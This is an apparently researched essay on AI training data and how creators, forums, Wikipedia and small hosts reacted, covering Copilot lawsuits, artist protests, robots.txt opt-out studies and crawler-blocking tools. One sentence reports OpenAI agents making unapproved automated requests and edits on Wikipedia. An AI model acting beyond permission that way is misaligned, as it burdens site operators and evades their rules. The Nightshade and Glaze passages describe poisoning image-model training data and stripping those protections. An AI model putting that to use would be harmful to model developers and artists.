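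Baack overstates the case in writing that GPT-3 would not have been possible without Common Crawl. The other four sources held 89 billion tokens. To reach the 300 billion used in training, OpenAI would have had to go through them about 3.4 times each, as it did with Wikipedia. The model would have seen less varied text and might well have been worse. OpenAI could also have crawled more pages itself, but using Common Crawl saved it time and money.

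Common Crawl's archive mattered much more to small groups. LAION's unpaid volunteers started from web pages that Common Crawl had spent more than a decade gathering, and EleutherAI's members could hardly have crawled the web on a similar scale. Once several models had used the archive, it also became a standard that other developers felt they had to follow. Baack quotes the BigScience project, which set out to choose the sources for its ROOTS corpus more carefully but still included Common Crawl data because leaving it out would have made comparisons with earlier models unreliable.

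Open licences seem to have mattered less than their prominence in the debate suggests. Google's researchers passed over a Creative Commons corpus, and OpenAI, as far as its paper shows, didn't check the licences of pages linked from Reddit. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that models trained on filtered web pages alone outperformed models trained on curated corpora, even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia and arXiv from those pages. Copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites may have remained, so the result doesn't fully show how models perform without volunteer-edited text. Free culture helped most by supplying clean files that developers could download in bulk, such as those from PubMed Central and the Stack Exchange archive.

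Of these norms, open access to web pages is the most likely to have been necessary. Every web corpus described here depended on it, including the private ones, because a company's own crawler too can only collect pages that websites let it access. If websites had admitted only crawlers they had approved, OpenAI would have had to negotiate with the sites behind 45 million links or settle for far fewer links.

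Books are the main evidence against even this claim. No custom allowed people to copy novels that were on sale, but developers used them anyway, through Books3 and the shadow libraries from which Anthropic downloaded millions of books. The ideals of Swartz and Elbakyan contributed to the supply of pirated books, but publishers and most authors had never accepted those ideals. Developers who badly wanted a kind of text and could download it sometimes did so without a norm that allowed it. A less permissive web would probably have slowed them down and raised their costs, and it would have hurt volunteers more than large companies. The size of these effects is unknown because no developer in these years tried to build a leading model from a web that was closed by default.

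## How programmers, artists, forum users and volunteers reacted, 2021 to 2026

Most people whose work went into these datasets found out from the products. A programmer recognised a function that a coding assistant had suggested, or an illustrator found pictures that strangers had generated in her style. Their communities had their own rules about sharing. Programmers complained mainly about missing credit, and artists about consent and competition. Forum users wanted to know who was profiting from their posts, while volunteers who ran public websites dealt with the cost of the crawling.

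### Programmers and Copilot

In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary and the largest host of open-source software, released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. It ran on a version of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on billions of lines of public code, much of it on GitHub.

Programmers who publish on GitHub expect other people to copy their code, usually on conditions. The appeals judge Eric Miller (2026) explains in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that one of the most common conditions is that any copy of the code must include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. Copilot supplied code without any of these. Within days of Copilot's launch, a programmer got it to reproduce a well-known routine from the video game Quake III, including the swearing in the comments. The game's code is under the GPL, but Copilot added a different licence. GitHub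 later estimated that about 1 percent of suggestions contained a passage of more than about 150 characters that matched the training code.

The Free Software Foundation called Copilot "unacceptable and unjust" that summer, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Another Open Source Group Blasts GitHub Copilot, Advocates Leaving GitHub* (2022). The foundation's firmest objection was that Copilot was proprietary and required a partly proprietary editor. It had not decided whether the training infringed copyright and invited people to submit papers on the question.

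The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that supports free software projects, spent a year asking GitHub for explanations about Copilot. According to *Give Up GitHub* (Kühn and Gingerich, 2022), it asked which court decisions supported the claim by GitHub's then chief executive that training on public data is fair use, and which licences and repositories were in the training set. It also asked why, if licences made no difference, Microsoft had not trained Copilot on the code of Windows and Office. GitHub eventually replied that a discussion seemed unlikely to change the Conservancy's position.

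The question about Windows was rhetorically strong but proved less than the Conservancy suggested. A company can believe that training on public code is lawful and still keep its unpublished code away from a model that might repeat it. But a company that gives this reason concedes that the model might repeat code, which was what the open-source programmers were complaining about.

In June 2022 GitHub began charging for Copilot, and the Conservancy responded by asking all free software developers to leave the site. It ended its own use of GitHub and stopped accepting new member projects that had no long-term plan to leave, though existing members could stay on GitHub. Some projects moved to Codeberg, a nonprofit host, and left a notice in their old repositories that they did not consent to Copilot's use of their code. The boycott had little visible effect on GitHub, which grew from about 83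 million accounts in mid-2022 to more than 180 million in late 2025. Leaving was hard for a project because its contributors, bug reports and automated tests were all on GitHub. Leaving also couldn't remove code from a model already trained on it, and anyone could upload a copy of an open-source project to GitHub.

Other programmers thought GitHub had done nothing wrong. WP Tavern's *Software Freedom Conservancy Calls for GitHub Boycott* describes a common view that GitHub had let software read open-source code and learn from it, as any programmer may. Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who later joined GitHub, argued in 2021 that supporters of copyleft were asking for stricter copyright than they had ever wanted before, and that a rule against learning from code would mostly benefit companies with large collections of proprietary software.

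In *Why is Copilot so bad?*, LtWorf (2022), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, answered this kind of argument. LtWorf wrote that free software programmers would be glad to have Copilot if copyright didn't exist and all source code were in the public domain. But copyright does exist, and people choose copyleft because they want their work to remain free. On this view, it is unfair for a company to enforce copyright on its own products while taking code from people who used copyright only to keep that code open.

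In November 2022 the programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick, working with a San Francisco law firm, filed a class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI on behalf of several anonymous programmers. The complaint accused the companies of breaking licence terms and violating section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids removing authors' names and copyright notices from works. It did not allege ordinary copyright infringement, which kept the companies' fair use defence largely out of the case. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, the trial judge dismissed most of the claims in May 2023, including fraud and interference with contracts. He later dismissed the section 1202 claim too, and the programmers appealed.

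On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the programmers. They had shown examples in which Copilot reproduced their code almost word for word, and the judges accepted that this created enough risk of harm for them to sue. But section 1202 forbids removing a notice from a copy of a work, and Miller reasoned that Copilot writes a new work that never contained the notice. The judges declined to consider whether the companies had broken the law by stripping notices from the training data, because the programmers had not raised that argument in time. Two claims for breach of contract remain, so a court may still decide whether open-source conditions bind a company that trains on the code.

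The appeal split the old alliance behind open culture. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*, the Authors Guild and several publishers' associations filed briefs supporting the open-source programmers, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work widely read, supported the companies. Writing for the foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision as a win for "internet users and programmers". The foundation feared that a broad right to attribution would threaten many ordinary uses of copyrighted work, regardless of its effect on Copilot.

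GitHub added an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching public code, and later a feature that shows the source and licence of matching code. These changes address near-verbatim copying, the programmers' best-documented complaint, but not objections to the training itself. Most programmers now use such tools. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey of about 65,000 developers, 76 percent used AI tools or planned to, but 65 percent named missing or wrong attribution as an ethical concern. Because programmers can use these tools and still have ethical concerns about them, high adoption is poor evidence that they consented to the training.

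### Artists

Illustrators had no equivalent of the open-source licence. They put finished pictures online so that clients could find them, and expected other artists to study and imitate the work but not to sell copies of it. Copyright law roughly matched these expectations, since it protects individual pictures but not styles. It used to take years of practice to imitate a style well, which limited how many imitators an artist faced.

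Stable Diffusion removed that limit in August 2022. A month later, *MIT Technology Review* reported that about 93,000 prompts on one site that collected generated images included the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, compared with about 2,000 for Picasso. Rutkowski found that searches for his name had started to bring up pictures he hadn't made.

In September 2022 the musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst and their colleagues released Have I Been Trained, a website that searches the LAION-5B dataset for a picture or a name. The search was possible because LAION had published its links. Many artists found their portfolios. One, who uses the name Lapine, found photographs of her face that a doctor had taken for her medical file in 2013. She had signed a form limiting their use to that file and didn't know how the photographs had reached the web.

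The site also let people ask developers to leave their pictures out of future training, and Stability AI agreed to respect these requests for the next version of Stable Diffusion. By March 2023 the list covered about 80 million images. Most came from agreements with whole platforms, so the total is a poor measure of how many artists took part.

The largest protest was on ArtStation, a portfolio site owned by Epic Games and widely used in the film and games industries. AI-generated pictures began to appear on its front page in early December 2022. Members then filled their portfolios with a red "no" sign over the letters AI, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022). 80 Level's *ArtStation Responds to the "No to AI-Generated Images" Protest* reports that thousands of artists joined.

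The ArtStation protesters had two objections, which news reports often treated as one. Some worried mainly about what AI images would do to the site. Jon Neimeister, a lead artist on a video game, told 80 Level for *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* that art directors used ArtStation to find people to hire and would leave if AI images flooded it. Others objected to the use of artists' work to train image generators. The storyboard artist Jessie Lam wanted AI images banned altogether, and complained that the generators had already scraped the site's artwork.

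ArtStation's moderators removed the protest images, as Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reports, and artists posted new ones marked "Round Two". The company introduced a "NoAI" tag for pictures that AI developers were not supposed to use. It did not ban AI images, explaining in a statement quoted by Mezha.Media that it didn't want to "become a gatekeeper" whose terms held back AI research and business. Know Your Meme's *ArtStation Anti-AI Protest* notes that the tag was off by default. Artists' work therefore remained available to AI developers unless they added the tag, just as a website remains open to crawlers unless it has a robots.txt file, and developers could ignore the tag. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who called part of the response "embarrassing", sued Stability AI with two other artists the following month.

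A similar site, DeviantArt, had made the opposite choice a few weeks earlier. It launched its own image generator in November 2022 and at first required artists to opt out of outside training one picture at a time. After a day of complaints, it marked every picture on the site as off limits unless the artist said otherwise, though developers could still ignore the mark.

### Glaze, Nightshade and the tests

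Some artists wanted protection that didn't depend on goodwill. *Glaze* (2023) describes a program that computer scientists at the University of Chicago developed with professional artists. The program makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. The picture looks almost the same to people, but a model that trains on it learns a different style.

Glaze first produces a version of the picture *x* in a very different style, for instance an oil painting in the manner of Van Gogh. Call this version *t*. An image generator represents each picture as a list of numbers, its features, written Φ. Glaze then looks for a small change δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

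|Φ(*x* + δ) − Φ(*t*)|² + α · max(*d*(*x*, *x* + δ) − *p*, 0)

The first term is small when the altered picture has nearly the same features as the Van Gogh version. In the second, *d* estimates how different the altered picture looks to a person, and *p* is the amount of change the artist will tolerate. The penalty, weighted by α, applies only to changes beyond *p*. A model trained on the altered pictures should associate the artist's name with the wrong style.

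The Chicago group ran user studies with 1,156 people from the artist community. Of the artists surveyed, 92 percent found the changes small, and 93 percent rated the protection successful. The artists were judging whether imitations looked convincing, at a time when few people had tried hard to defeat the tool.

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports a harder test of Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The researchers let Mist and Anti-DreamBooth change each colour value in a picture by at most 8 steps out of 255. They couldn't set this limit for Glaze because its code is closed and its developers declined to share a version with adjustable settings, so they used the public program at its highest strength. They found that an imitator could largely undo the protection with ordinary software and no special access to the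 tools, for example by adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with an upscaling program.

Glaze's developers have released updates, but these can't protect pictures that someone has already downloaded. An artist has to protect a picture before posting it, while an imitator can save the protected copy and wait for a better method of removing the protection. This would be true even if the next version of Glaze resisted every known attack.

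Nightshade, which the same Chicago group released in January 2024, is meant to deter unauthorised training by damaging the model. For example, it can alter a picture of a dog so that a model learns from it as if it showed a cat. In the group's tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt a single concept in a version of Stable Diffusion. People downloaded the program 250,000 times in its first five days. In 2025 another group presented LightShed, which recognised Nightshade's changes in 99.98 percent of cases and could remove most of them. No developer of a commercial image generator has reported damage from Nightshade. Developers might not disclose damage, but most also filter their data and can discard suspicious pictures. The tools seem to work best against casual imitators who don't clean the pictures, and to make slightly more work for everyone else.

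### What creators told surveys

DACS, which collects royalties for British visual artists, published a survey of about 1,000 artists and their representatives in January 2024. Seventy-four percent were concerned about the use of their own work in AI training, and 84 percent said they would license their work for AI if they were paid. The Society of Authors, a British union of writers, illustrators and translators, received about 800 answers to its own survey the same month. Twenty-six percent of illustrators and 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI.

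People who feel strongly are more likely to answer such surveys, and the Society of Authors had more than 12,000 members, so these percentages probably overstate the alarm among artists and writers in general. The reported losses also rest on what respondents believed, since translators rarely learn why a client stopped calling. In the DACS figures, most of those who worried about training would have allowed it for a fee, which suggests that they objected to the terms more than to the technology. In a 2024 academic survey of 459 artists, most wanted developers to disclose which art they had used, but they were divided on whether AI art was good for the field.

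Some artists welcomed image generators. In September 2023 more than 70 signed an open letter to the US Congress, organised with Creative Commons, arguing that generative AI lowered barriers to making art and that artists who used it should be heard too. Herndon released a model of her own voice in 2021 and invited others to sing with it. She shared the profits of approved works and thought artists should be able to permit such uses as well as refuse them.

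### Fan-fiction writers

Writers of fan fiction borrow characters from published books and films and share their stories for free. Their largest site, Archive of Our Own, belongs to a nonprofit that has long defended a broad reading of fair use, because fan fiction depends on it. But many of the site's writers were angry when they found signs of their stories in language models. In 2023, users of a commercial writing tool built on OpenAI's models noticed that its output reflected the sexual conventions of the "Omegaverse", a setting rarely found outside fan fiction.

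The writers' objection followed from a strict community rule that nobody should make money from the stories, which a paid writing tool broke, although the writers hadn't asked permission either. The archive had blocked Common Crawl's crawler in December 2022 and told writers they could restrict their stories to registered users. In April 2025 someone uploaded a dataset of 12.6 million of the archive's publicly visible works to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The nonprofit had it taken down with a copyright notice, but copies appeared elsewhere. Locking stories gave them some protection from crawlers but also shut out readers without accounts.

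### Reddit, Stack Overflow and the sale of volunteers' posts

Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts, but they accept terms that let the company copy and license them to others. For years this mattered little, because Reddit gave free access to posts through its API, which lets programs request them in bulk. Moderators used the API to run anti-spam tools, and independent programmers built popular phone apps on it. Volunteers used it to collect nearly everything on the site in an archive called Pushshift, which researchers and AI developers then used.

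In April 2023 Reddit announced that heavy users of its API would have to pay. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told *The New York Times* that Reddit didn't need to give its valuable data to some of the world's largest companies for free. The price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Christian Selig, who made the phone app Apollo, said that its users generated seven billion requests a month, which would cost about $20 million a year. He closed the app at the end of June.

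On 12 June 2023, more than 8,000 Reddit communities went private for at least two days to protest Reddit's new charges for API access. Most of the moderators were defending their apps and tools, which lost free access as a side effect of the new policy. AI training was a minor theme of the protest and came up mainly as Reddit's stated reason for charging, although the episode is often described as a revolt against AI. Reddit exempted some moderation tools and non-commercial apps for people with disabilities. It also warned moderators that it could replace them if they kept their communities closed, and most communities reopened.

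Reddit then sold access to its users' posts. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay about $60 million a year, and Reddit's IPO filing that month valued its data licensing contracts at $203 million. OpenAI signed a deal in May. Reddit shared none of the contract money with the people who had written the posts, although it let some active users and moderators buy shares at the IPO price. The moderators' unpaid work was worth at least $3.4 million a year, according to a 2022 study.

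Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, had made a stronger promise. It published all contributions under a Creative Commons share-alike licence and regularly released copies of the whole site, partly to guarantee that the company could never restrict access to what volunteers had written. When it paused these releases in 2023, users protested and it resumed them.

In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced that OpenAI would use the site's API to improve its models and would credit the site in ChatGPT. Some users tried to delete their best answers or replace them with protests. Moderators restored the answers, often within an hour, and suspended the users' accounts for several days. The company had the better legal argument, because contributors could not revoke the licence and the terms of use also let it "commercially exploit" their posts. Deletion would also have been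 futile, since the Pile and other corpora had included Stack Exchange answers for years. Deleted answers were most likely to hurt other programmers looking for help.

Stack Overflow had no exclusive right to sell, because the open licence already let anyone copy the answers on its conditions. OpenAI bought convenient, well-organised access and perhaps freedom from dispute over those conditions. Stack Overflow then tried to restrict access. From July 2024, people who wanted the bulk copy had to log in and promise not to use it to train a language model. Several users uploaded the files to the Internet Archive without that promise, as the licence allowed. These volunteers were defending the open licence against their own host, although the copies they released would also be available to AI companies.

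Stack Overflow had relied on people who got free answers sometimes coming back to answer others. That exchange weakened at the same time, because people who ask a chatbot don't return to the site to help. A 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus* found that in the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent relative to Russian and Chinese forums whose users had limited access to the chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because those countries differ in other ways, but the number of questions on Stack Overflow has continued to fall since.

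### The cost of being crawled

Wikipedia's contributors have less reason than most to object to AI training. They chose a licence that allows commercial use, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, supports anyone's right to copy its content in bulk. But the way companies fetched that content caused problems.

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that bandwidth for downloading images, videos and other media had grown 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. The figure is often quoted as if it covered all of Wikimedia's traffic, and even the Wikimedia Foundation's slides for internet engineers, *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, omit the fact that it covers only media.

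Bots also cost more per page than people do. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres around the world, close to readers. A request for a page that nobody nearby has read recently has to travel to one of the main data centres, which is slower and more expensive. People tend to read the same articles, while crawlers work through everything, including old pages that hardly anyone visits. Bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. If the two figures cover comparable requests, a bot's page view was roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to need a main data centre.

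The extra load left less capacity for sudden surges in traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled network traffic. For about an hour, some of Wikimedia's connections were full and pages loaded slowly. Mueller and colleagues concluded that although Wikimedia's content is free, its infrastructure is not.

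A volunteer who signs as HaeB thought the Foundation was partly responsible. Wikipedia's text can be downloaded in full as a few large files, but Wikimedia had offered no such copy of its 144 million media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted them all had to fetch them one by one. HaeB also quoted the Foundation's principle that it supports copying "regardless of motivation or purpose", which makes no exception for AI. The principle is meant to give volunteers some power over the encyclopedia's host by letting them take the whole encyclopedia elsewhere.

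That month, Wikimedia announced new rules asking people who download media files to stay below 25 megabits per second. HaeB wondered what this would mean for someone who wanted to copy the collection. If the average file were three megabytes, the collection would total 432 terabytes, and downloading it at the permitted speed would take more than four years. A limit that protects the servers can therefore make the right to copy almost impossible to use, unless Wikimedia also supplies the files in bulk.

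Mueller replied that bulk files would help researchers but probably wouldn't stop the companies from crawling. Crawlers were also fetching text that was already available in bulk, along with the Foundation's bug tracker and code review pages. Companies that crawl millions of sites seem to prefer one tool that works everywhere to a special arrangement with each host, so even a host that gives everything away can't expect them to download its bulk files instead.

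The Wikimedia Foundation also fears losing Wikipedia's readers. In 2025 it revised its methods for counting traffic after finding that bots had been posing as people (heise online, *Wikipedia*). The corrected numbers showed that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent in a year (Search Engine Journal, *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*). The Foundation blamed AI answers and social media but couldn't measure how much each contributed. Its draft plan for 2026–27 estimated that Wikipedia had 1.5 billion monthly readers and about 273,000 editors, or about one editor for every 5,500 readers. Since editors and donors start as readers, a long decline in visits could shrink both groups, a risk the Foundation also stressed (404 Media, *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*).

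Khattar and Kostakis (2026) argue in *Mining the commons* that AI companies have broken a bargain with Wikipedia's volunteers, in a way that is "legally fine, but not ethically". Wikipedia chose from the start to allow both public and corporate uses, and search engines have profited from its articles for two decades, which weakens their complaint that contributors can't allow one and refuse the other. Their case is stronger on what Wikipedia gets in return. Search engines sent it readers, but a company that crawls the site and answers questions itself may send few while leaving donors to pay for the traffic. Wikimedia has responded by promoting a paid service for heavy users.

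By 2026 some of the visitors were AI agents, which browse websites to complete tasks. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports on an investigation the Foundation published in October. The Foundation found that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests and attempted edits without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots, and that they may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It asked that AI systems at least identify themselves, so that nonprofit sites can choose how to deal with them. Koster had asked robot authors for the same thing in 1993.

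### Smaller hosts and Anubis

Smaller hosts had fewer defences. Read the Docs, which publishes manuals for open-source software, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, which cost it more than $5,000. Its daily traffic fell by 75 percent after it blocked AI crawlers. Drew DeVault, who runs the code host SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that he was spending 20 to 100 percent of his working time in any given week dealing with aggressive crawlers. In a 2025 survey by an international association of research repositories, more than 90 percent of 66 respondents had encountered aggressive bots, many of them more than once a week. In another survey that year, 39 of 43 libraries, museums and archives had seen traffic rise, and 27 of the 39 blamed bots collecting AI training data.

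Both samples are small, and institutions having trouble had more reason to reply. The load on hosts is well documented, but they often can't tell who is behind the requests. Many crawlers are disguised as ordinary browsers and spread their visits over thousands of home internet addresses, so some of the traffic that hosts attribute to AI companies may come from data brokers or other businesses.

Website owners can't rely on robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore, or on blocking individual addresses, since a crawler may use thousands. In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso, whose own server had been overwhelmed by requests from Amazon's crawler, released a free program called Anubis that requires a visitor's computer to complete a small computing task before it can open a website. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, adopted it, as did several other open-source projects and the United Nations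 agency UNESCO.

When a browser requests a page, Anubis sends back a string of characters and a short program. The program adds a number to the string, runs the result through SHA-256, a function whose output is in effect random, and checks whether the output begins with enough zeros. If not, it tries another number. Each character of the output is one of 16 symbols, so finding four leading zeros takes 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average. The server checks the answer with a single calculation, then gives the browser a cookie, a small file that lets it skip the task for about a week.

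The method had strong results at first. GNOME's administrators counted 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, and only 3 percent passed. Most of the other 97 percent probably came from crawlers, but some will have come from people who closed the page or used a browser that couldn't run the program.

Anubis is less effective against a determined company. A single server that makes two million attempts per second solves the task in about a thirtieth of a second, and could gain a week's access to 10,000 sites in under six minutes. An old phone may need many seconds to solve one task. Anubis therefore worked mainly because most crawlers didn't run the program, and some have since started to. Codeberg, the host that some of Copilot's critics had moved to, reported in August 2025 that crawlers were solving the tasks and overloading it again.

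Anubis also inconveniences ordinary readers. The wait is barely noticeable on a fast laptop, but some phone users reported delays of up to two minutes when a site raised the difficulty. People who turn off JavaScript, the language in which such programs run, could not get in until later versions offered another check that site owners can enable. The Free Software Foundation, whose servers were under heavy attack from crawlers, refused to use Anubis. The foundation's administrators compared Anubis to malware because it makes visitors' computers do calculations that the visitors didn't ask for and don't benefit from.

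Without such a gate, administrators have sometimes used blunter methods. In March 2025 an administrator of Fedora, a version of Linux, temporarily blocked all of Brazil because they couldn't separate crawlers from people in the traffic to its code site.

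## Websites block AI crawlers and challenge Common Crawl, 2023 to 2026

Few website owners blocked a whole country, and most who objected to AI training instead added a few lines to robots.txt, which addresses crawlers by name. Owners could ask CCBot to stay away, which kept their pages out of later Common Crawl releases. But until August 2023, OpenAI hadn't published a name for a crawler that collected training data, so owners couldn't refuse OpenAI's own crawler without refusing every robot they hadn't heard of.

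### A crawler with a name

In August 2023 OpenAI announced that its crawler was called GPTBot and would follow robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) that OpenAI had already trained its flagship model by then. Blocking GPTBot could therefore affect only later models, and OpenAI could still get older copies of a site's pages from Common Crawl.

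Many publishers immediately blocked GPTBot by name. Medium's chief executive, Tony Stubblebine, announced that Medium would block AI crawlers because their owners had "leached value from writers". According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the share of the 1,000 most popular websites blocking GPTBot rose from 5 percent in August 2023 to 35.7 percent a year later.

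Other AI companies also published names for their crawlers, and the largest now use a different name for each purpose. OpenAI collects training data with GPTBot, builds a search index with OAI-SearchBot, and sends ChatGPT-User when a person asks the chatbot to open a page. A site can therefore refuse training and still appear in AI search results, but its owner has to find every name and keep the list up to date.

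### The first large measurement

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined about 14,000 websites behind three public training corpora: C4, RefinedWeb and the Allen Institute's Dolma. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each corpus, about 3,950 after removing duplicates, and added 10,000 chosen at random from the ten million that appear in all three. They used the Wayback Machine to collect monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

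"Consent in Crisis" (2024) counted a site as restricted if its robots.txt file closed the whole site to a crawler from at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. In mid-2023, restricted sites supplied about 1 percent of the tokens in each corpus studied, and by April 2024 they supplied 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, with C4's largest sources at about 28 percent. News sites changed most, with restricted sites supplying 3 percent of the news text in 2023 and nearly 45 percent a year later.

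These percentages estimate how much of C4's text a developer could no longer collect again while respecting every site's restrictions. C4 itself, which dates from 2019, lost no text, and anyone can still download it. The estimate is too high for most developers, because a site that blocked only GPTBot counted as restricted for everyone. Sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9 percent of the text from C4's largest sources. The figure was 13.3 percent for Common Crawl and for Anthropic, 9.8 percent for Google's AI models and 4.1 percent for Meta. Someone who rebuilt C4 from a new Common Crawl release would therefore have lost less than half as much text as the 28 percent figure implies.

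Site owners seem to have blocked the companies they had heard of. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many administrators didn't know about the smaller developers or couldn't keep up with new names. Some also got the names wrong. On 4.5 percent of the sites, robots.txt blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic said were not its crawlers, but did not block ClaudeBot, the one it had documented.

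Terms of service restricted far more text than robots.txt did. Sites whose terms forbade crawling or AI use supplied about 45 percent of C4, though the random sample was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 28 to 58 percent. Much of this restriction had little to do with AI. Across the three corpora, restrictions on crawling in terms of service had grown by 26 to 53 percent in the past year, so roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of them predated that year. Terms that mentioned generative AI became common only in 2024.

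A site's terms of service and its robots.txt file often disagreed. Terms can forbid commercial use or competing services, but robots.txt cannot express those restrictions. Many sites had terms that prohibited crawling but no matching rule in robots.txt, so a crawler that checked only that file would have crawled them anyway. Longpre and colleagues report that 35.1 percent had such terms and no robots.txt file. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that almost all of C4's largest sources had one by 2024, and the figure may include sites whose file restricts nothing.

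### Why the studies disagree

Later studies found very different rates. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used Google Chrome's list of the million most visited websites. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, tried to cover ordinary sites instead by crawling every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain recorded in recent Common Crawl releases. Of the 3,445,751 sites that answered, 45,837 (1.3 percent) had opted out of AI training. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 technology startups.

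| Study | Sites | Date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 2,000 largest sources | April 2024 | Full block of any of seven organisations | 26.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Random sites in all three corpora | April 2024 | Full block of any of seven organisations | 3.4% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 1,000 most visited | September 2025 | Block of GPTBot | 25.2% |
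| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 1 million most visited | September 2025 | Block of GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Lawenda | German sites in the world's top 10,000 | October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 31.3% |
| Lawenda | All listed German sites | October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% |
| Lawenda | All listed Czech sites | October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 3.82% |
| Mehri and colleagues | Startups | October 2026 | Block of any of seven training crawlers | 3.2% |

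Popularity explains most of the spread in opt-out rates. In Lawenda's five countries, sites on a worldwide popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Rates also vary by type of site. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4 percent of shopping sites blocked GPTBot, compared with more than 14 percent of news and politics sites. Startups want customers to find them, and few block AI search crawlers. Mehri and colleagues, who run a company that measures visibility in AI answers, found only three that did. A crawler's name in robots.txt is a poor sign that the site blocks it. Ninety-eight startups named GPTBot in their files, but only 11 blocked it from any of the pages tested.

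PPC Land's figure of 35.7 percent for the top 1,000 sites in 2024 is higher than Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's 25.2 percent for 2025. The difference doesn't show that sites reopened, because the two figures may come from different lists of popular websites. About a fifth of the top 1,000 sites on the Chrome list, for example, are pornographic. In their own data, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that blocking of GPTBot had risen since summer 2023, while blocking of Google's search crawler stayed flat.

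Researchers who take a list of sites from Common Crawl's archive will also undercount refusals, because sites that block CCBot rarely get into the archive. Lawenda measured the error in Slovakia by drawing 10,000 domains at random from the national registry's public list of every domain. Of the reachable sites on Common Crawl's list, 2.94 percent had opted out, compared with 4.78 percent of those missing from it. Nearly all of the difference came from sites that blocked CCBot. Overall, Common Crawl's list missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

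The vast majority of websites have stayed open to AI training, but those that restrict it have the most text and the most readers.

### Opt-outs that nobody chose

Lawenda also compared the files with the templates of website platforms to find out who had written each opt-out. A default set by a platform or hosting company accounted for 78 percent of opt-outs in the Czech Republic and 71 percent in Slovakia. In the other three countries, the share was between 15 and 20 percent.

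Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops and writes their robots.txt files. Between mid-August and mid-September 2026, it seems to have added a line to thousands of these files that allowed search but refused AI training. Customers could change the setting, but about 60 percent of the Czech shops had the line, and nearly all the others had no such line. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 percent. Lawenda estimates that platforms account for about 90 percent of the difference between the Czech and German rates, which might otherwise seem to reflect national attitudes.

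Few website owners block AI crawlers when they have to turn the block on themselves. Squarespace, an American website builder, offers a setting that blocks them, and 0.19 percent of its live sites in the five countries use it. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds them up, offers to write the rules for its customers, but at most 2.1 percent of the sites it serves in those countries have accepted the offer. IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant changes the setting, and 95 percent of its shops have the block.

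These numbers weaken the argument that silence in robots.txt means consent, because most site owners keep the default setting. For the same reason, many recorded refusals are poor evidence of objection. A Czech shopkeeper whose site blocks AI crawlers by default may never have thought about AI training, or may want chatbots to know about the shop's products. EU law expects the rightholder to reserve rights in the work, and Lawenda notes that it is still legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts.

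### What stays open

News organisations had led the blocking from the start. Fletcher (2024), cited by Lawenda, found that 48 percent of the most used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. In 2026 Southern reported that the marketing company BuzzStream had checked 100 news sites and found that 79 percent blocked at least one training crawler.

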